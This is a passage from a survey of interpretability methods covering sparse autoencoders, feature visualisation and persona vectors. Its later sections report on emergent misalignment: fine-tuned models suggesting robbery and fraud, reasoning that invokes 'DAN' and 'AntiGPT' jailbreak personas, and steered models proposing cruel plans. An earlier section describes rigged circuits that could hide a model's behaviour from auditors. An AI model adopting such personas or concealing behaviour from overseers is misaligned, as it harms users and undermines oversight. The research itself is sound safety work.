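The difference of means and linear probes both need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one layer of a model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe the standard design:

1. The encoder turns the activation h into a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). Each entry of z belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. Most entries should be zero.
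2. The decoder gives every latent a direction, multiplies each direction by the latent's entry in z, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions.
3. Training changes both matrices to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when ĥ is close to h. The second is the sparsity penalty, and α sets how much it counts.

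The penalty is needed because there are more latents than dimensions, so many combinations of latents give the same reconstruction. For example, suppose five latents have the directions of the regular pentagon, each with length 1, and the activation is (2, 0), which is twice the first direction. The first latent can reconstruct it exactly with a value of 2, and so can the two neighbouring latents together, with a value of 3.24 each. The penalty is 2α in the first case and 6.47α in the second, so training favours the first.

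A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly study TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents, of which 64 can be active at a time.

### Are the directions found or made?

Researchers hope that the directions autoencoders learn are the features the model itself uses. There are several reasons to doubt this, two of which concern how autoencoders divide up concepts.

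Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe feature splitting, in which a single latent in a small autoencoder may correspond to several more specific latents in a larger one. The number of features therefore depends partly on how many latents the researchers chose.

The second is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general latent should also cover. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and others, in which one latent stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent can fail to activate on "lion". The sparsity penalty helps explain why. If the two directions are perpendicular and both latents activate with a value of 1, the penalty is 2α, where α is the penalty's weight. If the "lion" latent's direction combines both, that latent can represent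 the word alone with a value of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41α. Similarly, a latent for sycophancy might stay at zero on flattery about poems because a more specific latent had absorbed it.

Another approach is to retrain the same autoencoder from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with the same data in the same order. They matched latents between the two autoencoders first by encoder vectors and then by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 30% of latents were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward block of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For smaller autoencoders on a model with 160 million parameters, the share was 42%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a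 given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the latents that did not recur across runs were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

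Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They matched latents by their decoder directions alone, also with a threshold of 0.7, and then counted how many latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and how many in at most 5%. They compared several types of autoencoder:

| Type of autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% of runs |
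|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most repeatable type also gave the worst reconstruction. With TopK, longer training reduced the share of latents that almost never recurred until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

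These unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones activate, and this still damaged reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones did. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

Although the individual latents changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same part of activation space, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data that had 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. The autoencoders found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the confined features recurred only about 25% of the time. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so different runs can represent it with different axes.

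Several groups have proposed ways to make training more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues list methods that tie the learned directions to typical data points, train on text the model generated, or arrange latents in a fixed order. They also built a new autoencoder from the latents that recurred most often across many runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. They caution that this does not show a single training run could achieve the same.

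A latent that recurs across training runs is more likely to reflect something in the activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable. Automated explanations of those latents still scored well, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a latent means anything. But even a recurring latent may differ from the feature the model uses, because repeated runs share their data and loss and could split or absorb features in the same way every time.

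### Days on a circle

Some features do not lie along a single direction. Engels and others (2025) found that the days of the week form a circle in model activations, which counts against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and others found this circle, and another for the months, in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

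Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring days are 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4° apart. Two perpendicular directions span the plane of the circle, and we can choose the first to point at Monday.

| Day | Angle | Projection onto the Monday direction | Projection onto the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
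| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both project to 0.62 on the Monday direction, so that value alone does not distinguish them. Wednesday and Saturday also share a value, as do Thursday and Friday. Adding the second direction makes all seven days distinct. A slightly tilted single direction would also give seven different values, but they would not follow the order of the week.

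The difference of means can miss a feature that the model represents as a circle. Suppose researchers want a direction for "the next day" and subtract the activation for each day from the activation for the day after it. From Monday to Tuesday the difference is (−0.38, 0.78), and from Thursday to Friday it is (0, −0.87). The seven differences lead once around the circle and back to the start, so their average is zero. The researchers would find no direction for the next day, although the model represents the order of the days. Getting from each day to the next requires rotating the activation, and adding a fixed vector cannot do that for all seven days.

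Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models of about 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral. The spiral is shaped like a coiled spring, which combines a line with a circle. If it made one turn every ten numbers, 23 and 33 would have the same angle but different heights. A linear probe could predict a number's size well from the height alone, so researchers might never notice the circle.

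### Several dimensions or a curve

A feature can need more than one direction in two ways. First, it may be linear but have several dimensions. For example, a city's location has a latitude and a longitude, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that linear probes can read both from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. If a model represents the two numbers along two directions, they can vary separately, and their combinations fill a flat area.

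A curved feature uses only some of the points in the space it occupies. In the table, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle, where there is no day. The point halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday, has the same angle but is 4.5 times as far from the centre. Mixing two activations therefore does not necessarily produce one that represents something in between.

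The two projections in the table are linear functions of the activation, so position in the plane is a two-dimensional linear feature. The day itself is not a linear feature, because it corresponds to a position along the circle in that plane.

Researchers call curves, and curved surfaces of any dimension, manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) finds that an autoencoder can capture a manifold globally, with a small group of latents whose directions together span the space it lies in, such as the plane of the circle. It can also capture a manifold locally, with latents that each cover one stretch of the curve, such as one latent per day. A latent for Monday looks like any other single-direction feature, so someone who inspects latents one at a time would not notice the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest searching for groups of latents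 instead.

Circles can be consistent with the idea that features are directions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and others (2026), who trained toy networks on correlated features. Under some conditions, the features' directions formed clusters and rings that resembled structures found in language models. A circle of days could therefore consist of seven ordinary features, each with its own direction, with neighbouring days close together because they tend to appear in the same texts. The observed positions alone are not enough to tell whether the circle is seven separate features or a single curved one.

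### One direction for a trait

The evidence for circles and spirals comes from days, months and numbers, and traits may be simpler. But sycophancy could have either kind of structure even if we find a single vector for it, because the difference of means gives one vector however the activations are arranged.

If sycophancy has more than one component, a "sycophancy direction" computed as a difference of means is an average whose angle depends on the mix of examples. Suppose replies with only excessive praise lie at (1, 0), replies with only agreement with false claims at (0, 1), and frank replies at (0, 0). If half of the sycophantic examples contain only praise and half only false agreement, the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5), and both kinds of reply project to 0.71 along it. If 80% contain only praise and the rest only false agreement, the difference is (0.8, 0.2), and replies with praise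 project to 0.97 while replies with false agreement project to 0.24.

Averaging also loses information if a trait requires two things at once. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines a concept as a region where several attributes all exceed their thresholds. A bird, for example, has feathers and lays eggs. Suppose a reply counts as sycophantic only if both of its attributes are above zero. The activations (1, 1) and (3, −1) both project to 1.41 on the direction halfway between the two attributes, but only the first counts as sycophantic. The paper's experiments cover categories such as animals and food, so whether traits work this way is an open question.

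To test for several components, researchers can compute a direction from the examples of praise alone and check how well it separates new replies with false agreement from frank ones. They can then compute a direction from the examples of false agreement and test it on praise. If each direction works about as well on the other kind of reply as on its own, one direction is a reasonable summary. If either works much worse, they need at least two. This test is more informative than the cosine between the two directions, since even vectors built from scrambled pairs of examples can have high cosines.

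Testing for a curve requires graded examples, such as replies that people have rated from very frank to very flattering. Researchers average the activations at each level and compare the directions of the steps from one average to the next. Apart from noise, the steps all point the same way if the trait follows a straight line, and gradually turn if it follows a curve.

Suppose the averages follow a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The straight direction from one end to the other still ranks the replies correctly. But adding half the difference to the frank end gives (0.5, 0.5), while moderately flattering replies lie near (0.71, 0.71). Researchers can steer the model to both points and compare the text. If only the point on the curve produces moderately flattering replies, the straight direction can rank replies but does not accurately describe how the model represents the trait.

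## What feature visualisation shows about a direction

A direction computed from examples of flattery has a name from the start, because researchers chose the examples. Single neurons and the latents of a sparse autoencoder have no names, so researchers have to find out what they respond to, usually by feature visualisation. They either construct an input whose activation extends as far as possible along the direction, or search a collection of real inputs for those whose activations extend furthest. Both methods come from work on networks that classify images, and most tests of their reliability used such networks too. For language models, searching is the standard method.

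### From noise to a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, construct images that produce a high activation in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. They start from random noise and compute the gradient, a list of how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. They change each pixel in proportion to its entry in the gradient, then repeat the process with the new image. Most of their pictures took 2,560 steps. Researchers call this method activation maximisation.

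Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness a on the left and b on the right, both between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes 2a − b. For the grey image (0.5, 0.5), its activation is 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1), because brightening the left pixel raises the activation twice as fast as brightening the right pixel lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, the image becomes (0.7, 0.4) and the activation rises to 1. After four more steps, both pixels have reached their limits at (1, 0) and the activation is 2. The final image has a bright pixel beside a dark one, so we would guess that the neuron detects edges.

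The same procedure works for any number computed from the activations, such as the value of one neuron at one position in the image, or of a channel, which is the same detector applied at every position. Olah and his co-authors used channels for most of their pictures. For an arbitrary direction, the number to maximise is the dot product of the activation with that direction.

Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy:

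- Penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step. This also discourages real edges.
- Shifting, rotating and scaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Using a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result natural. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't always tell which model a detail came from.

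The choice of remedy affects the picture, so a visualisation partly reflects its maker's idea of what an image should look like. Using only real photographs would avoid this problem, but Olah and colleagues point out that photographs also contain things that merely accompany whatever activates the neuron. For example, the photographs that most activate a detector for blue sky might all show aeroplanes.

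A single optimised image can also show only one of the things a neuron responds to. One such image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When several images were optimised together, with a penalty for similarity, some had no eyes, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another neuron responded to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to cars.

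### Neurons compared with other directions

If single neurons respond to such mixtures, other directions might be easier to interpret. In earlier studies, Szegedy and others (2013) found that random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, but Bau, Zhou and others (2017) found that neurons were interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. They give no count, and they hand-picked the random directions they show.

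Someone who visualised enough random directions would also get some convincing pictures, so a meaningful-looking picture is weak evidence that a direction plays a special part in the network.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) searched systematically for better directions. They ran images through an early layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, and grouped similar activations using K-means, a standard clustering method. Each group gave them a direction. They scored each direction by taking the five images with the highest projections onto it and using a second network to measure how alike those images looked. The 256 directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 neurons and directions from a simple sparse autoencoder.

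The researchers had checked the second network's judgments of similarity against a large set of human answers. Agreement was moderate in early layers, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they used an early layer. The measure also seems to favour K-means, because K-means groups images with similar activations and we would expect images near the middle of a group to look alike. The same gap between neurons and K-means directions appeared in untrained networks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that directions other than individual neurons can be interpretable, but it doesn't show that training placed features along the directions K-means found.

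### Neurons for Spider-Man and for emotions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) used both optimised and real images to study neurons in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI trained to connect images with text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Other neurons respond to particular famous people or to emotions. A photograph and a written word have almost no shapes in common, so these neurons seem to respond to a subject, whatever form it takes.

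A CLIP neuron that responds to pictures of angry people detects anger in the input. It doesn't show that CLIP is angry, so an emotion neuron shouldn't be read as an early example of a trait direction, though it may look like one. Similarly, a direction in a language model that responds to flattering text doesn't by itself show that the model flatters people. The mistake is easier to make with a language model because it also writes text and could be flattering somebody.

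An appealing label for a neuron can also be too narrow. CLIP's neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and OpenAI found that activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Searching through neurons can also miss things that a model represents. CLIP often recognises that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along some other direction or in a more complicated shape.

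### How well people can predict activations

If a visualisation explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new images activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that strongly activated one channel of Inception-V1, along with others that activated it very little. They then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

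With synthetic references, participants were right 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and without references they did little better than that. With real photographs, they were right 92% of the time, more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People who knew such networks well did no better than people who didn't. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

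The main experiment had only 10 participants and a second had 23, but a much larger study confirmed that photographs help people more than synthetic images do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks. Participants scored around 80% with photographs, and they did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict, and two of the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet.

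All these results come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activations. This small change lowered accuracy sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic. The harder task would have been unfair if the strongest activations had formed a separate cluster, but the researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly.

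The drop matters for trait directions because most replies don't lie at the far end of a direction. Suppose the ten texts with the highest projections are all grovelling flattery. A reply at the 85th percentile might be mildly flattering, or just polite, or contain many adjectives, and we can't tell which from the top ten texts. In CLIP, one of the researchers found that some neurons respond to different things at medium and at strong activation. Examples from a direction's whole range therefore give a better picture of it. They are easy to find by searching real inputs but difficult to construct.

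These studies tested individual units, which may respond to several features at once. This may explain some of the poor scores, and directions that represent a single feature might score better.

### Pictures that mislead

A visualisation can also be completely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered Inception-V1 so that visualising a unit that responds to feathers in photographs would produce a picture of a doughnut. Their circuit works because optimised images look nothing like photographs at any stage, from the first noise to the final picture.

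1. A small classifier looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation.
2. One unit copies the network's doughnut detector, but a large negative number switches it off when the classifier outputs 1.
3. A second unit copies the feather detector, and a large negative number switches it off when the classifier outputs 0.
4. The final unit adds the two copies.

Suppose the feather detector outputs 3, the doughnut detector outputs 1, and the large number is 100. For a photograph, the doughnut copy is 1 − 100, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the final unit gets only the 3 from the feather copy. During activation maximisation, the feather copy is 0 and the final unit gets 1 from the doughnut copy. The gradient then depends only on the doughnut detector, so the image turns into a doughnut.

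The researchers built such a circuit for every unit in the last layer and could make each unit's visualisation show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. For a different network, they made a second version that didn't use a classifier. All 512 units of a layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide part of a model's behaviour from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether this will become realistic, and present the circuits mainly as proof that a unit's picture can fail to reflect its behaviour.

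They then checked an unaltered Inception-V1. If a synthetic cat picture shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic pictures scored about 0 against photographs of the same class. The similarity rose only in the last third.

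An optimised image lacks the lighting and backgrounds of a photograph, so some difference is expected. But the similarity stays low in middle layers, whose units supposedly respond to parts of objects. The test covers one method and the final layer of one network, so it doesn't show that every visualisation is misleading. It still gives good reason to doubt that these pictures show the steps the network takes to classify photographs.

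### Different units with the same picture

Better optimisation would not remove the problem completely, because we can know where a function is highest and still know little about its other values. The two-pixel neuron computes 2a − b. Its highest value is 2, at the image (1, 0), and its lowest is −1, at (0, 1). A second neuron that computes a − 2b + 1 has the same highest and lowest values at the same two images, so even perfect visualisations of the two neurons would be identical. Yet for an image with two bright pixels, (1, 1), the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0. The midpoint of the range is 0.5, so the first neuron's output is closer to its maximum and the second's is closer to its minimum.

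Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds very widely. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them, and uses any method to predict its activation on new images. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the method is wrong on some image by at least half the range. Always guessing the midpoint would do no worse. The result covers units in neural networks, including trained ones, and even units as simple as the two in the example. The images are guaranteed to be enough to predict a unit's activation only if the unit is constant or a straight-line function of a single number. If the unit is known to change slowly from one image to the next, they can at least show which extreme a new image's activation is closer to.

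The proof is compatible with people doing far better than chance in the prediction studies. It concerns what the pictures guarantee about an unknown unit, and trained networks may be far from the worst case. We can learn how far only by testing predictions on new inputs, and the studies above show that the predictions get much worse away from the extremes.

Knowing the direction exactly doesn't avoid the difficulty. Anyone with the activation can easily compute its projection onto the direction, but the activation is a complicated function of the image or text, and we need the visualisation to help us understand that function.

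Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisations for exploration. Researchers can guess from a picture that a unit detects fur, then test the guess on other images. Geirhos and colleagues advise always combining optimised pictures with real examples, but warn that someone with access to the model can manipulate which real examples activate the unit most strongly, too.

### Texts in place of pictures

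Activation maximisation is awkward for language models because it relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed gradually. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) mentions earlier work that synthesised inputs for single neurons in a small model of images and language. Most researchers instead run a large collection of text through the model and list the passages with the highest projections onto the direction, called the top-activating examples.

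This method can mislead in its own way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through it and took one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from the final layer. Then they looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons.

In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as the announcement of plans for a football stadium. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

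Neuron 221 was not an exception, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in BERT also looked as meaningful as neurons. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top-activating examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random selections.

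Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. Sentences from different datasets lie in different regions of activation space, and a simple linear classifier can tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Suppose each activation has two numbers and we look for high values of the first. Suppose also that the Quora questions lie around (0, 10), with questions about songs at (3, 10), and the Wikipedia sentences lie around (0, −10), with sentences about dates at (3, −10). Both groups project to 3, the highest value in their dataset, but they are 20 apart along the other axis. Sentences that lie close together in BERT's activation space also tend to have similar meanings. The top sentences from each dataset usually come from one small neighbourhood, so they look consistent even along a random direction.

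Mistakes by the annotators may explain some of the patterns. But the researchers don't conclude that BERT has no meaningful directions. They distinguish two kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only among the activations of one dataset. To look for both kinds, they tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as sentences activated a neuron more strongly. Within any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the question-answering dataset.

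A trait direction could easily stand for a dataset-level concept, meaning one that holds only within a particular dataset. Suppose the customer reviews that score highest along a direction are all flattery. In medical conversations, the same direction might pick out reassurance, or long words. A researcher who looked only at reviews would call it the flattery direction and would not see that the name fails elsewhere.

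Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that each promote one particular next token, and argues that their roles should be more consistent across datasets. Each set of top examples drew on at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the Pile. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in special contexts, such as ordinary prose. It leaves activations below the maximum to later work.

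### Descriptions in words

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many for people to read ten passages for each. Researchers therefore often give the top-activating passages to another language model and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. The paper on feature textualization objects that such explanations depend on the predictions of a second model, which is itself a black box. A stronger reason for caution, described in the previous section, is that automated descriptions scored well even for latents of a network with random weights. A description based on the top passages, however fluent, also misses whatever those passages leave out.

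Another way to turn a direction into words uses no examples. It takes the dot product of the direction with each token's output vector and lists the tokens with the highest results. The model scores the next token in the same way, using its final vector in place of the direction. For example, if the direction is (1, 2) and the output vectors for "villain" and "nurse" are (2, 3) and (1, −1), the dot products are 8 and −1. Adding the direction to the model's final vector would therefore raise the score of "villain" by 9 relative to "nurse".

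Top-activating texts show what comes before the direction becomes active, while the token list shows which tokens the direction would promote if it acted directly on the output. Many later layers can change the effect of a direction in a middle layer, so the token list is a hint about that effect rather than a measurement of it.

### The toxic persona

The best-known study of a character-like feature used both kinds of list. It examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. For example, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

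Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for directions that changed during this training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, through the original model and through nine versions trained on obviously incorrect answers. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
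3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the 10 latents that most increased misaligned answers.
4. They interpreted these 10 from their top-activating passages in web text and chat data, using their own reading and descriptions by OpenAI's o3 model. They also listed the tokens closest to each direction.

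The latent that ranked tenth in the second step had the strongest control over emergent misalignment, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. The latent was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. It could also be used to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and in some cases it revealed a problem before tests of the models' answers did.

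The models' written reasoning also supports the idea of a persona, independently of how anyone interprets the latent. The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by rewarding it for bad answers. In its reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", or to characters such as "AntiGPT" and "DAN", which people use in prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Models rewarded for correct answers did this much less often.

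In this study, Wang and colleagues first selected latents for their effect on behaviour, then labelled them by looking at what activated them. The study therefore shows that a direction with a known effect has a sensible description, but doesn't test whether one can predict the effect from a description.

### Choosing features by their descriptions

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to testing this. The researchers compared two versions of each of four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, one trained on subtly harmful advice and the other on good advice from the same field. For each model, they listed the 200 latents whose activations had risen most and the 200 whose activations had fallen most. Most of these latents had nothing to do with behaviour and responded to things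 like the layout of a prompt. They then used automated descriptions to select about 30 latents per model that seemed relevant, such as those for sarcasm, manipulation or refusals.

Of these candidates, 20% induced misalignment when the researchers steered the well-behaved versions with them. For comparison, they also steered three of the models with 50 latents each, drawn at random from the 200 that had shifted most. They recorded the highest share of misaligned answers that each latent could produce while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The averages were:

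| Model | Latents chosen by description | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The descriptions clearly contained information about the latents' effects, since random latents did almost nothing. But about four in five of the latents with a suitable description did not produce the behaviour. The size of the shift in activation did not correlate with the effect of steering.

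The strongest latent was in Gemma 3 27B. Its top-activating texts are attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and Vetter and colleagues consider it similar to OpenAI's toxic persona. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. The model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. In Gemma 2, the three strongest latents led to quite different answers to the same prompt, a difference that a single label such as "evil persona" would have hidden. One produced demands for worship, another strict rules for men and women, and the third calls for mass mobilisation.

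Vetter and colleagues also ran one million web documents through the models to find those that most activated the latents with a causal effect. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts, as the latents' descriptions suggested. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, which suggests that the texts that activate such a feature are not enough to instil the behaviour. When they had a language model turn the same content into pairs of instructions and responses, training on the pairs did change behaviour. They suspect that the response format, or the phrasing of model-written text, plays an important part.

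The texts that activate the Gemma 3 latent are things a user might write to an assistant. The latent could therefore be highly active while the model reads such a request and then refuses it, as an emotion neuron in CLIP is active when somebody in a photograph is angry. A visualisation is evidence of what activates a direction, at least for inputs like those tested and near the top of the direction's range. Researchers have to change the direction to find out what it does to the model's replies. A list of texts also can't show whether the model tends to behave that way without such changes, which is a separate question.

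## How a character trait is given a direction

Research on character traits usually starts with a description, such as "agrees with the user regardless of the evidence", and computes a direction from it, whereas feature visualisation starts with a direction and looks for a description. In 2025 Runjin Chen and four co-authors published a largely automatic procedure for computing directions from descriptions and called the results persona vectors. Most later studies of traits use this procedure with small changes. Its last step is the difference of means from the film-review example, but the model under study writes the examples itself.

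### From a description to a vector

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the procedure to empathy and other traits in a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

1. They chose a trait and had a second language model write ten system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. Five prompts elicited the trait and five suppressed it. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and active listening, and its counterpart asked for detachment and attention only to facts.
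2. The second model also wrote 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 400 answers.
4. A third model, the judge, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the trait. The researchers kept answers to the eliciting prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the suppressing prompts that scored below 50.
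5. For each remaining answer, they averaged the residual stream over all the answer's tokens, separately at each layer.
6. They averaged the results within each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

At a given layer, the trait direction is v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻, where h̄⁺ is the average activation over the answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ is the average over the answers that don't.

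Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also had the judge score each answer for coherence and discarded the incoherent ones. This filtering matters most early in training, when a model's answers may be close to gibberish.

### Steering and monitoring

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the trait's vector to the residual stream while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the formula h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖, where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v/‖v‖ is the trait's unit vector, μ is the average length of activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. Multiplying by μ keeps the added vector in proportion to the layer's activations, so c = 0.2 adds a vector of length 10 if their average length is 50, and a vector of length 100 if it is 500.

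The original formula adds α · v without adjusting for the model's scale. Within a single model, the same α also changes the activations more for traits with longer vectors.

To monitor a trait, researchers project the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the trait direction, without intervening in the model. At that point, the model has processed the whole prompt but has not started its reply. A high projection onto a flattery direction could therefore be an early sign of a flattering reply.

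Karny and colleagues built this into a tool for people who design their own chatbots. It takes the last token of the designer's system prompt, projects its activation onto vectors for 16 traits, and shows the rescaled results in a circular diagram. Because the tool uses only the system prompt, it gives the same scores whatever the user later asks. An instruction to be supportive might lead to sycophancy only when a user proposes something foolish, and the score cannot reflect that. The tool also applies the vectors to a single token of a prompt, although they were computed from averages over answers.

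In an online study, participants' expectations of their chatbots did not match the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. The researchers compared these expectations with activations, so their conclusion that people misjudge their chatbots holds only if the activations predict behaviour. The tool increased users' trust without changing how they revised their prompts.

### Choices that shape the vector

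The procedure is automatic only after researchers have made several choices, and each of them can change the direction.

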